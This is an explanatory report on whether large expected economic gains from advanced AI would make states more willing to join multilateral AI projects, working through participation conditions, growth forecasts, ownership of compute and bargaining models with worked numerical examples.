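# Do large expected economic gains make states more willing to join multilateral AI projects?

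## What is a multilateral AI project, and when does a state have reason to join one?

In a multilateral AI project, several governments jointly fund and govern the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many also address the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Private companies currently develop frontier models, mainly in the United States, with Chinese companies some distance behind.

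The usual argument for a joint project starts with cost. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that a single training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and that the cluster of machines to run it on would cost roughly ten times as much. Few companies or governments could afford that.

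The economic gains from a multilateral AI project might far exceed the cost of joining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could by definition perform every kind of work. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought, suggests that allied states might therefore join even on terms that favour the United States, because a small fraction of the benefits would still be worth an enormous amount. But large expected gains could just as easily make states less willing to join, since governments may fight harder over how to divide them and the leading country may prefer to keep them for itself. Judging which is more likely requires being clear about what such a project is, whose consent it needs and what a government compares when it decides.

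### Joint development and its neighbours

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty that limits AI. Two rival powers agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities, continue their safety research, and pay for monitoring to catch secret advances. Each country keeps its own laboratories and owes the other no share of their earnings.

Some proposals combine restraint with joint development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several draft treaties that would forbid anyone to train a model above a certain amount of compute except in a single international laboratory. One draft sets the limit at 10²³ arithmetic operations and another at 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, so either limit would have covered it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look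 like* (2026) proposes a joint project whose members agree to stop training frontier models outside it. A state that joined would give up its own programme as well as paying its contribution.

Supply-chain coalitions are looser. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which the EU joined in June 2026, aims to secure the supply of chips and their materials and improve coordination among partners, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). It doesn't commit its members to building a model together. Neither does the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. China, its main backer, describes it as a body for international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

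A country can also buy access to another country's models. It can then use the technology, but it has no vote on how the developer runs it and no claim if access ends. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, less than two weeks after the company had extended it to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that foreigners own shares in AI companies. They would then receive part of the profits, but their governments would not be running a project together.

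### The main proposals

Belfield prefers a US-led project with allied democracies and the large Western AI and chip companies. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which groups partner countries into tiers according to what they pay. A country's tier determines how much technology it receives and how early.

Others take CERN as their model. Its member states founded the European particle physics laboratory in 1954 and fund it publicly, and each has one vote. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that some advocates of a "CERN for AI" would confine it to safety research and let companies build frontier models. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre with long-term public funding and warn against diluting the concept.

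A multilateral AI project could also be a commercial body modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a satellite communications network. Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the service they used and received a return. Forethought's 2026 plan would apply this model to AGI, with nine founding countries and the United States holding a majority of the equity.

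A consortium could also form without either of the two leading countries, the United States and China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address this option to middle powers, countries with real resources or influence but no leading AI developer of their own. Alone, they write, such countries must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weakened by not using them. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains why training is the part worth sharing. Training costs the same however many people later use the model. Running the finished model costs more as use grows, but each country can do that on its own machines.

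A project under the United Nations would have the widest membership. Forethought considers it more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, but also less feasible, and thinks it could be deadlocked in the Security Council.

### Who would have to agree

The United States is the leading state, meaning the one whose developers are ahead. Abecassis and colleagues put its share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. A project can form without the United States, but it would start with a small share of the world's compute.

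The proposals disagree about China. Belfield thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is high. Forethought would leave China out of the founding group and invite it later, presuming that the United States would refuse anything else. Forethought concedes that a project without China brings a greater danger of racing or conflict.

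Several smaller countries have chip suppliers that the United States cannot easily replace. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and firms in Japan and South Korea supply other steps. Unlike most allies, these governments could withhold something the leading state needs. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to keep Chinese participation possible, so the government with jurisdiction over the most important chipmaker would have no founder's vote. Other middle powers bring less critical assets. Belfield mentions British and Canadian researchers, and cheap, plentiful energy in Canada, France and Scandinavia.

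Private firms hold most of what governments would pool, including almost all AI chips and the leading models, so a state that signs a treaty must still buy, hire or compel the companies on its territory. Forethought proposes contracting development out to one or more companies and letting companies buy non-voting equity. Belfield wants the project to include private investment because companies are already willing to spend tens of billions. Unless its government compels it to take part, a company will compare joining with carrying on alone.

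None of this settles whether anyone should build a multilateral AI project. Forethought tentatively favours one, while *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues instead for a treaty with red lines and verification. States have joined many unwise ventures and stayed out of some good ones, so whether large gains would make them join is a question about their incentives, separate from whether the project is a good idea.

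### The participation condition

No authority can force a sovereign state into an international agreement. Economists who study environmental treaties therefore begin from voluntary membership, and Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, require that a country which joins should receive at least what it could get by acting alone. For an AI project the condition can take this form:

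*sV* − *c* ≥ *d*

Here *V* is the joint gain, what all members together would get from the project, and *s* is the share of it that goes to the state in question. The term *c* covers what membership costs that state, including any loss of control. The outside option, *d*, is what the state would get if it did not join. Rearranging gives the smallest acceptable share, at which the state is indifferent between joining and staying out:

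*s*\* = (*c* + *d*) / *V*

If the smallest shares the members would accept add up to more than 100% of the joint gain, no division will satisfy everyone. In money terms, the joint gain has to cover the sum of every member's costs and outside options.

The cost *c* includes lost control, which accountants can't count, as well as money, staff and chips. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could carry most votes by itself, but it would need the consent of other founders before the project deployed a model. The amount it would pay to be able to deploy without that consent belongs in *c*. The profits it would have made from a purely American programme belong in *d*, and counting them in *c* as well would make joining look worse than it is.

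A state's outside option depends on what the others do after it refuses to join, so it can differ from the state's present position. Forethought expects that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would lose most of their influence over the technology and much of the benefit, and might at worst lose all power to protect themselves. Staying out could then leave a middle power much worse off than it is today, which gives it a reason to accept a modest share. A rival project of their own would improve the allies' outside option, though Belfield, who raises the idea, considers it a distant second best.

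A country that stays out of a climate agreement still enjoys the cleaner air, so its outside option is high. For this reason, typically only two or three countries sign in the early models of environmental treaties that Grabisch and colleagues review. An AI project can deny non-members access to its AI models and profits, which should weaken the temptation to stay out, but less so if it shares benefits with them. Forethought proposes reserving a tenth of the equity for all countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and any benefit a country can get without joining raises its outside option.

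A leading state that stays out of a multilateral project is gambling that it will win the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* examines the related decision of whether to join a treaty that restrains both sides in such a race. A country will stay out if it is far enough ahead, values victory highly and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. But under assumptions the paper considers plausible, even a country with an 80% chance of winning may still join, because a race risks disaster for the winner too. The country that is behind can also improve its offer until the leader accepts.

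### An example with two states

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates how outside options limit a bargain. A seller will accept £50,000 or more for a house and a buyer will pay up to £70,000, so any price in between benefits both. Suppose that, if their talks broke down, the seller could expect a profit of £3,000 from selling to someone else and the buyer a profit of £7,000 from buying another house. Neither will accept a deal worth less to them than that, so the range shrinks to between £53,000 and £63,000.

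The same reasoning applies to a leading state and a partner considering a joint AI project worth $100 billion a year. Alone, the leading state would make $50 billion and the partner $10 billion. Membership costs each of them $10 billion, including the value of the control they give up. The leading state therefore needs at least $60 billion from the project, or 60%, and the partner needs at least $20 billion, or 20%. Both would accept any split that gives the leading state between 60% and 80%. At 70%, the leading state makes $60 billion after costs instead of $50 billion, and the partner makes $20 billion instead of $10 billion. At 85%, the partner would refuse to join because it would make only $5 billion after costs.

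A deal is possible only if such a range exists, but the range does not guarantee one. Muthoo stresses that parties who would all prefer some agreement to none may reach one only after a damaging delay, or never, because each is holding out for better terms.

The example also shows why "large gains" is an ambiguous phrase. It can refer to the joint gain, *V*. It can refer to what each member takes home from the project, *sV* − *c*. Or it can mean how much better off a member is than it would have been outside, *sV* − *c* − *d*. Only this last quantity enters the condition directly, since a state joins when it is zero or more. The other two can be huge while it is negative, as happens if the prize grows tenfold and the two states turn out to be able to earn just as much apart as together:

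| Billions of dollars a year | First case | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leading state's outside option | 50 | 900 |
| Partner's outside option | 10 | 100 |
| Costs and loss of control, both states together | 20 | 20 |
| Left over to divide | 20 | −20 |

With a 90–10 split of the larger prize, the leading state would net $890 billion and the partner $90 billion, many times what they would get in the first case. Both would still refuse, because each would make $10 billion more by staying out. The result depends on the numbers, and a larger prize that the two could reach only together would widen the range of splits both would accept. A forecast that AGI will add trillions of dollars to world output is an estimate of *V*, and it doesn't measure how much of that money the United States or the Netherlands could get without joining a project.

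## How large are the expected gains, and which countries would get them?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from about 1% more output after ten years to 45% growth every year. The widest gap is between forecasters who expect AI to take over part of people's work and those who ask what would happen if it could do all of it. International bodies mostly forecast partial automation. Supporters of a joint AGI project have full automation in mind, so their case depends on much less certain estimates.

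### If AI does part of the work

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) starts from a baseline in which the world's productivity, its output from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by about 0.8% a year. It adds the effects of AI in three scenarios for 2026 to 2039. In the first, AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, the midpoint of published estimates. In the second, it adds 1 point. In the third, productivity worldwide grows by about 2.7% a year, matching the fastest decade on record in any economy. For comparison, electricity may eventually have added 0.9 points a year in Europe, after decades of redesigning factories, and information technology about 0.5.

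*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 report by the US Council of Economic Advisers, collects earlier estimates of AI's effect on GDP. One of the lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects a 7% increase in world GDP over the same period. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimates an increase of 20 to 45% for the United States if AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

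The World Trade Organization (WTO) projected in a September 2025 report that by 2040 AI would raise world GDP by 12 to 13% and world trade by 34 to 37%, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025). An extract published by WITA, a Washington trade association, shows that the WTO's simulations add AI services to a standard trade model, lower the cost of trading and shift tasks from workers to AI.

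*The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), projects that AI will raise world GDP by between 1.3% and nearly 4% after ten years. They start with a benchmark productivity gain and adjust it for each region by how many of its jobs AI could affect and how ready the region is to use it. They then use a model of the world economy to estimate the effects on investment, prices and trade.

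At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion a year, each extra 1% is worth about $1.2 trillion a year. The World Bank percentages below are the bank's yearly figures compounded over fourteen years.

| Forecast | Reached by | Extra world output | Worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, low | after ten years | 1.3% | $1.6 trillion |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high | after ten years | nearly 4% | nearly $5 trillion |
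| World Bank, first scenario | 2039 | about 9% | $10 trillion |
| WTO, from Reuters | 2040 | 12–13% | $15 trillion |
| World Bank, third scenario | 2039 | about 30% | $36 trillion |

### Why the forecasts differ

Acemoglu and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same basic formula, but their results differ by a factor of almost ten. The formula multiplies together the share of work that AI could affect, the fraction of that work that would be profitable to automate, the labour cost saved, and labour's share of all costs. Cerutti and colleagues set out the first three inputs, and the results imply a labour share of about 57% in both cases.

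| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Part of it profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The estimates differ most on how much work AI can affect, which accounts for a factor of three. The other two inputs together account for another factor of three. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is itself very uncertain, ranging from 0.7% to 12.4%.

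Acemoglu took his first two inputs from research published in 2024. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months, so his low figure is a poor guide to what current models could do. It may still predict fairly well what businesses will do with them, because fewer than a fifth of US firms use AI, according to the World Bank, and the productivity studies cover early adopters, who may gain more than later ones.

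The Council also argues that investment in AI seems to rule out the lowest few estimates, because this spending raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody makes good use of it. The IMF also put the contribution of technology investment much lower, at about 0.3 percentage points over the first three quarters of 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Americans import much of the equipment, and the IMF found that in the last quarter of the year those imports offset the effect of the spending on US growth.

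### If AI does all of the work

The forecast of 45% growth a year comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, which the Council of Economic Advisers cites for the case in which AI can perform every human task. At that rate, output doubles in less than two years and grows about fortyfold in ten. Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less output. If machines could do every job, including making more machines, that limit would disappear, and companies could keep reinvesting their profits in machines that earn more profits.

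Automated research could speed up growth further, because AI would be improving the technology it runs on. In some models, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the result means that these models include nothing to slow growth down.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the main objection, which concerns tasks that AI can't do or can't improve. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 90% of them for free. Every worker can move to the remaining 10%, and output can rise tenfold, but no further until people get better at those tasks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in a 2026 paper that slowly improving human labour holds back growth in this way, and Jones calls such tasks "weak links". In another 2026 model, a singularity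 is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The bottleneck argument is stronger against infinite growth than against very large gains. In the example above, output still rises to ten times its present level, and with 99% of tasks automated the limit would be a hundred times. How soon an economy would approach such limits depends partly on how fast it can build data centres and robots. But if developers do build AGI, the $5 trillion a year in the IMF paper's high scenario could be far too low.

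### How the benefits of use would spread

A country can gain from AI without owning any. Its hospitals, factories and offices buy access to a model and get more done. The regional figures from Cerutti and colleagues describe gains of this kind. AI enters their model as a rise in each region's productivity, and the model doesn't track the profits of the companies that supply it. Combining their growth figures with their data on the size of each region gives its share of the world's gain in the high scenario:

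| Region | Rise in GDP after ten years | Share of the world's gain | Worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 32% | $1.6 trillion |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 19% | $1.0 trillion |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 19% | $1.0 trillion |
| China | 3.5% | 14% | $0.7 trillion |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 6% | $0.3 trillion |
| Emerging economies elsewhere | 3.2% | 5% | $0.3 trillion |
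| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 1% | $0.05 trillion |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 3% | $0.1 trillion |

The United States comes first because more of its jobs involve work that AI can affect and its institutions and networks are better prepared for AI. China is well prepared too, but more of its people work in manufacturing. The authors acknowledge that AI-driven robots could make this less of a disadvantage than their method suggests.

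These gains are uneven but not very concentrated. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output and would get about a third of the increase. Low-income countries would grow by half as much in percentage terms, though they would receive little money because their economies are small. The gap is even narrower in the share of jobs that AI could make more productive, which the World Bank puts at 16.2% in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income countries, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026).

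These estimates assume that everyone can use the technology. Cerutti and colleagues also model a world in which export restrictions and chip shortages halve the productivity gains of low-income and emerging economies other than China. The percentage gain in the United States is then more than three times that in low-income countries, instead of twice. Europe, Japan and other advanced economies keep full access in this scenario, so Cerutti and colleagues do not estimate the effect of an order like the one in June 2026 that briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

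Countries that fall behind also lose more when growth is fast. A country that adopts every advance ten years after the leader is 18% poorer than the leader if the leader grows by 2% a year, and 84% poorer if the leader grows by 20% a year. The economist Rafael Proenca applies this reasoning to the developing world in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. If AI transforms growth in rich countries, late adoption in his central scenario leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they could have been.

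### Who owns the chips and takes the profits

Profits depend on ownership, which is far more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest estimate of where the world's AI chips are, from October 2026 and based largely on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A year-old estimate in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* put China's share at 15%, but the counting methods differ, so its share may not have fallen by a third. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

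Europe's share of the world's AI computing power looks small. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have around 15% of the world total, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%.

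A data centre's location is only a rough guide to who owns it, since an American company can own one in Finland. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

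Some countries without leading models already make a great deal of money from the AI boom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the main exporters of AI hardware (South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand) beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea's economy grew at an annualised 7.5%, more than four times the rate the IMF had projected in April.

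*What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 essay, uses a simple trade model to show how ownership of AI could affect incomes. The model has a rich North with many skilled workers and a poor South with few. AI replaces skilled workers and lowers their wages everywhere, which narrows the gap in average wages between North and South. But the money employers used to pay those workers now goes to the owners of the AI, and in the model 80% of it goes to the North, so the income gap widens. To prevent that, the South would have to receive around two thirds of AI profits. It currently holds a low single-digit share of the world's AI capital.

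The essay acknowledges that its model attributes all inequality between countries to skills, which explain only about half of it. The model also omits investment, which can reverse the result for wages. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso and colleagues model robots that substitute for labour in general and find that better robots widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In both models, poor countries fall behind unless they acquire more of the machines.

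Large profits also require limited competition. If many companies offer equally good models, the price falls towards the cost of electricity and chips, and most of the benefit goes to users. The essay acknowledges this but considers it fair to assume that AI companies will keep enough market power to earn high profits. Whether they do may depend on how far the best models stay ahead of cheaper ones.

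### Who has a stake in a joint project

The IMF paper's figures are for a world without any multilateral AI project. Europe's $1 trillion a year comes from buying and using AI, and European countries would get it whether or not they joined a project, so it is part of their outside option in the participation condition. A project can offer them more secure access to the models and a share of the profits, which now go mainly to American shareholders. Counting the whole trillion as a reason to join would greatly exaggerate the project's appeal.

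How much a country gains from a multilateral AI project depends on what would happen without it. If American companies compete on price and the US government lets them sell abroad, a country such as Italy can get most of the benefit by buying from them, and will pay little for a seat on the project's board. If one company dominates, or the US government restricts exports, buying becomes a much worse option and membership becomes more valuable.

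Members of a project would be both its owners and some of its largest customers. High prices would raise their dividends but also raise costs for their own hospitals and factories. Low prices would also help countries that had stayed out, unless the project charged them more. A member with a small shareholding and a large economy should prefer low prices. The United States, which would hold most of the shares under Forethought's plan, would have more reason to want high ones.

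Chip exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan sell to every competitor. A successful joint project could reduce their sales if it stopped its members from training frontier models elsewhere, because it might then need fewer chips than several rival programmes. They might therefore ask for more in return than their financial contributions would suggest.

The poorest countries have the least to contribute to a multilateral AI project and could lose a great deal if they are excluded. According to the World Bank, they host less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, compared with 40% for middle-income countries. Hosting more data centres wouldn't by itself give them much of the profit. *What will AI do to global inequality* points out that the owners pay the host country for land and electricity, and that these payments hardly rise when AI becomes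 more valuable.

### What governments expect

The US Council of Economic Advisers compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let the first industrial countries pull away from the rest, and asks whether a second "Great Divergence" will follow. It says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI and quotes the president's promise to win the race. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the question and the aim in April. A government that thinks this way expects large gains from staying ahead on its own, which raises the value of staying out of a multilateral project.

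The Council excludes AGI from its analysis, although it agrees that AGI would bring explosive growth. The official American assessment therefore contains no estimate of the gains that Forethought's proposal would divide. The Council says AI-led growth may be especially important to China and Europe, whose economies have slowed. American negotiators who believe this may expect Europeans to accept a smaller share of the gains.

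It also reports that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, grew by 2.5% a year on average between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7. That growth came before the partnership existed, so membership can't have caused it.

Governments in developing countries hear conflicting advice about AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says they can benefit without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models" if they adapt what they import to local languages and needs. The UN Development Programme warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries. In October the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI was increasingly shaping nations' economic fortunes, and Patel (2026), in *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*, reported that a small group was getting most of the benefit.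 Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves many of these governments with limited room for costly AI programmes and recommends that they concentrate on adopting the technology.

Economists are also split over how widely the gains will spread. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next ten years (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). Finance ministers can therefore find credible support for widely different views of what AI will be worth.

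A government's choice of forecast can determine whether it accepts an offer. Suppose a partner would receive 5% of a joint project's earnings and needs $20 billion a year to cover its costs and match what it could get outside the project. It should join only if it expects the project to earn at least $400 billion a year. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of $270 billion to $480 billion a year for the entire US economy, so a minister who trusts his forecast would probably decline. A minister who expects AGI to do all the work would expect the project to earn more than $400 billion a year and would sign.

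## Why might a larger prize make agreement easier?

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue, in a single sentence of Forethought's report on Intelsat, that allies would join a multilateral AI project on terms favouring the United States because even a small share of the gains would be a fortune. They put the market for satellite communications at about $23 billion and the market for AI, before anyone has built AGI, at more than $600 billion.

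MacAskill and Hadshar present this as a possibility but don't develop it. Their report is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The series introduction describes most of the work as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications are.

A prize large enough to make a 1% share valuable may also make refusing to join more valuable. Whether a larger prize makes agreement easier therefore depends on how much it raises the value of a state's share compared with the value of staying out.

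### Where the idea comes from

In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) considered what would happen to conflicts over resources if AI multiplied the world's resources by a thousand. The title alludes to Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of the new total, B's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and A again takes 90%, B's holding rises from 0.5 to 100, which is 200 times what it had before, though B would still prefer an even split.

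The growth also weakens A's motive for taking so much. Drexler assumes that the value of wealth is logarithmic, so every doubling adds the same amount, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Trying to take nearly everything risks a conflict, and A now has far more to lose from one.

Drexler makes this point with graphs, but a simple calculation also shows it. Suppose A can accept an even split or try to seize 90%, and that a failed attempt leaves A with only what it has today. If the total will grow by 50%, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 41%. If the total will grow a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92%. The logarithmic scale accounts for much of A's caution. If A valued resources in proportion to their amount, a 56% chance would be enough even in the thousandfold case.

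In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn ask how policy should change if machines greatly surpassed human intelligence and could do almost all human work. They point out that a very rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for as little as 0.1% of its GDP. In another example, 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year and provide advanced healthcare. That would require a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, or about six doublings.

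Offering its partners terms this generous would cost the leading state very little, but it would still need a reason to do so. Bostrom and his co-authors stress that even slight concern for other people's welfare might lead a state to give enough, but that a state with no such concern would give nothing, however rich it became.

They also argue that countries should want to insure themselves against losing. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, and most actors value each extra dollar less as they grow richer. Most would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to share some of the gains, much as homeowners benefit from fire insurance. This gives even a self-interested state a reason to join, but only while the outcome is uncertain, because a state that is sure it will win has nothing to insure against.

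Bostrom and colleagues discuss which policies would be desirable. MacAskill and Hadshar use similar reasoning to suggest what states might do, which requires stronger assumptions about what governments want.

### When the size of the prize matters

In the earlier example of a project worth $100 billion a year, the leading state needed 60% of the joint gain and its partner needed 20%. The next table shows what they would need if the gain grew tenfold, assuming for now that both states value money in proportion to its amount.

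| Joint gain per year | What else grows tenfold | Leading state needs | Partner needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | (original example) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| $1,000 billion | Outside options and costs | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| $1,000 billion | Outside options only | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| $1,000 billion | Nothing | 6% | 2% | 92% |

When everything grows in proportion, both states demand the same shares as before, so a larger prize does not widen the range of acceptable splits. But the amount left to bargain over rises from $20 billion to $200 billion. Both states would therefore lose more if talks failed, though each could also gain more by holding out.

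A larger prize can make agreement somewhat easier because some costs of joining are fixed. Sending negotiators, getting a treaty through parliament and setting up an organisation cost about the same whether the project earns $100 billion or $1,000 billion, so a partner that would refuse to join for a small return might join for a large one. It might also accept a smaller percentage of a larger prize, but if what it could earn alone grows in proportion to the prize, the partner in the example will never accept less than the 10% it could earn alone.

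Loss of control may be the largest drawback of joining, and it probably grows with the prize. Needing partners' consent to deploy a model would matter much more if the model could do all economic work than if it only answered customers' questions.

Whether a larger prize makes agreement easier depends most on each state's outside option, which is what it would get without joining. A country with no prospect of building AGI can't earn more by trying alone when AGI becomes more valuable. If it also had no other way to benefit, it would accept almost any share that covered its costs. But most countries expect to buy access, which becomes more valuable as AI improves. The leading state's outside option grows faster still, since it might keep almost the whole prize. A larger prize is therefore most likely to make agreement easier for weak allies that fear exclusion, and it gives much less reason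 to expect the United States to make an offer.

### If extra wealth matters less and less

So far we have assumed that a state values an extra billion dollars the same however rich it is. Drexler's logarithmic scale, on which an extra billion is worth less to a richer state, changes the result even if a state's chance of winning the prize on its own stays the same.

Let a state's present wealth be 1 and let the prize be *G*, so that *G* = 100 means a prize worth a hundred times what the state has now. If the state goes alone, it wins the whole prize with probability *p* and otherwise keeps its present wealth. If it joins, it receives a share *s* for certain. On a logarithmic scale the two choices are equally good when

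ln(1 + *sG*) = *p* ln(1 + *G*)

which is the same as

1 + *sG* = (1 + *G*)ᵖ

Solving for *s* gives the smallest share the state would accept:

| Prize, as a multiple of present wealth | 10% chance of winning alone | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 52% | 87% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 32% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 15% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |

A state that valued money in proportion to its amount would demand 10%, 60% or 90% in every row.

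A state with a 60% chance of winning everything could accept as little as 15% of the prize because, on the logarithmic scale, each additional gain in wealth is worth less. With a prize of 100, winning would make the state 101 times as rich, and a 15% share would make it about 16 times as rich. Winning is only about 1.7 times as valuable as the 15% share on this scale, so a 60% chance of winning is worth no more than a certain 15%.

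Two rivals with equal wealth might have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning the prize. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they demand 100% of the prize between them and have nothing to gain from a deal. On the logarithmic scale, they demand 84% between them when the prize is 1, but only 20% when it is 100, which leaves four fifths of the larger prize to bargain over.

This is the best case for the argument, and it relies on several assumptions. One is that the prize is large compared with what the state already has. The most optimistic scenario in the IMF paper adds nearly 4% to world output. If the prize were worth 4% of what a state already has, a state with a 60% chance of winning would demand 59.5% of it, hardly less than the 60% it would demand if it valued every extra dollar equally. Even a prize worth 30%, about the proportional gain in the World Bank's fastest scenario,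 only lowers its demand to 57%. The size of the prize changes a government's position much only if the government believes in something like full automation.

The same prize is larger relative to a small country's economy than to a large one's. A gain of $5 trillion a year is about a sixth of the United States' annual output, but five times the output of a $1 trillion economy. A small country should therefore be willing to settle for a low percentage of the prize sooner than a large one would. Its lower chance of winning is a separate reason to settle.

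A larger prize does less to make agreement easier when a state is confident of winning. A state with a 90% chance of winning still wants 63% of a prize of 100, and a state that is certain to win wants the whole prize, however large it is. The leading state could therefore become harder to satisfy as its lead grows, even while forecasts of the total gain are rising.

The example also assumes that the loser gains nothing, although countries that don't own AI can still benefit from using it. Suppose a state that loses the race can get a tenth of the prize by buying access. If its chance of winning is 10%, it now demands 17% of a prize of 1 and 13% of a prize of 100. It will never accept less than about 12.6%, however large the prize, because what it gets if it loses grows too. Cheap and reliable access to American models would remove most of the effect that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

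Losing could also leave a state poorer or less secure than it is today. A state with a 60% chance of winning a prize equal to its current wealth would accept 52% of the prize if losing left its wealth unchanged, but only 15% if losing would halve its wealth. That risk lowers the share it demands as much as making the prize a hundred times larger. A government that says it wants to join because AGI will be enormously valuable may be thinking of this danger as much as the profits.

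Finally, the logarithm is only one way to model how states value wealth. Suppose instead that value rises with the square root of wealth, so a state must become four times as rich to be twice as satisfied. A state with a 60% chance of winning then needs at least 56% of a prize of 1, or 40% of a prize of 100, to agree. Extra wealth still matters less and less to this state, but it won't accept less than 36% however large the prize is.

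### Do governments value wealth and power this way?

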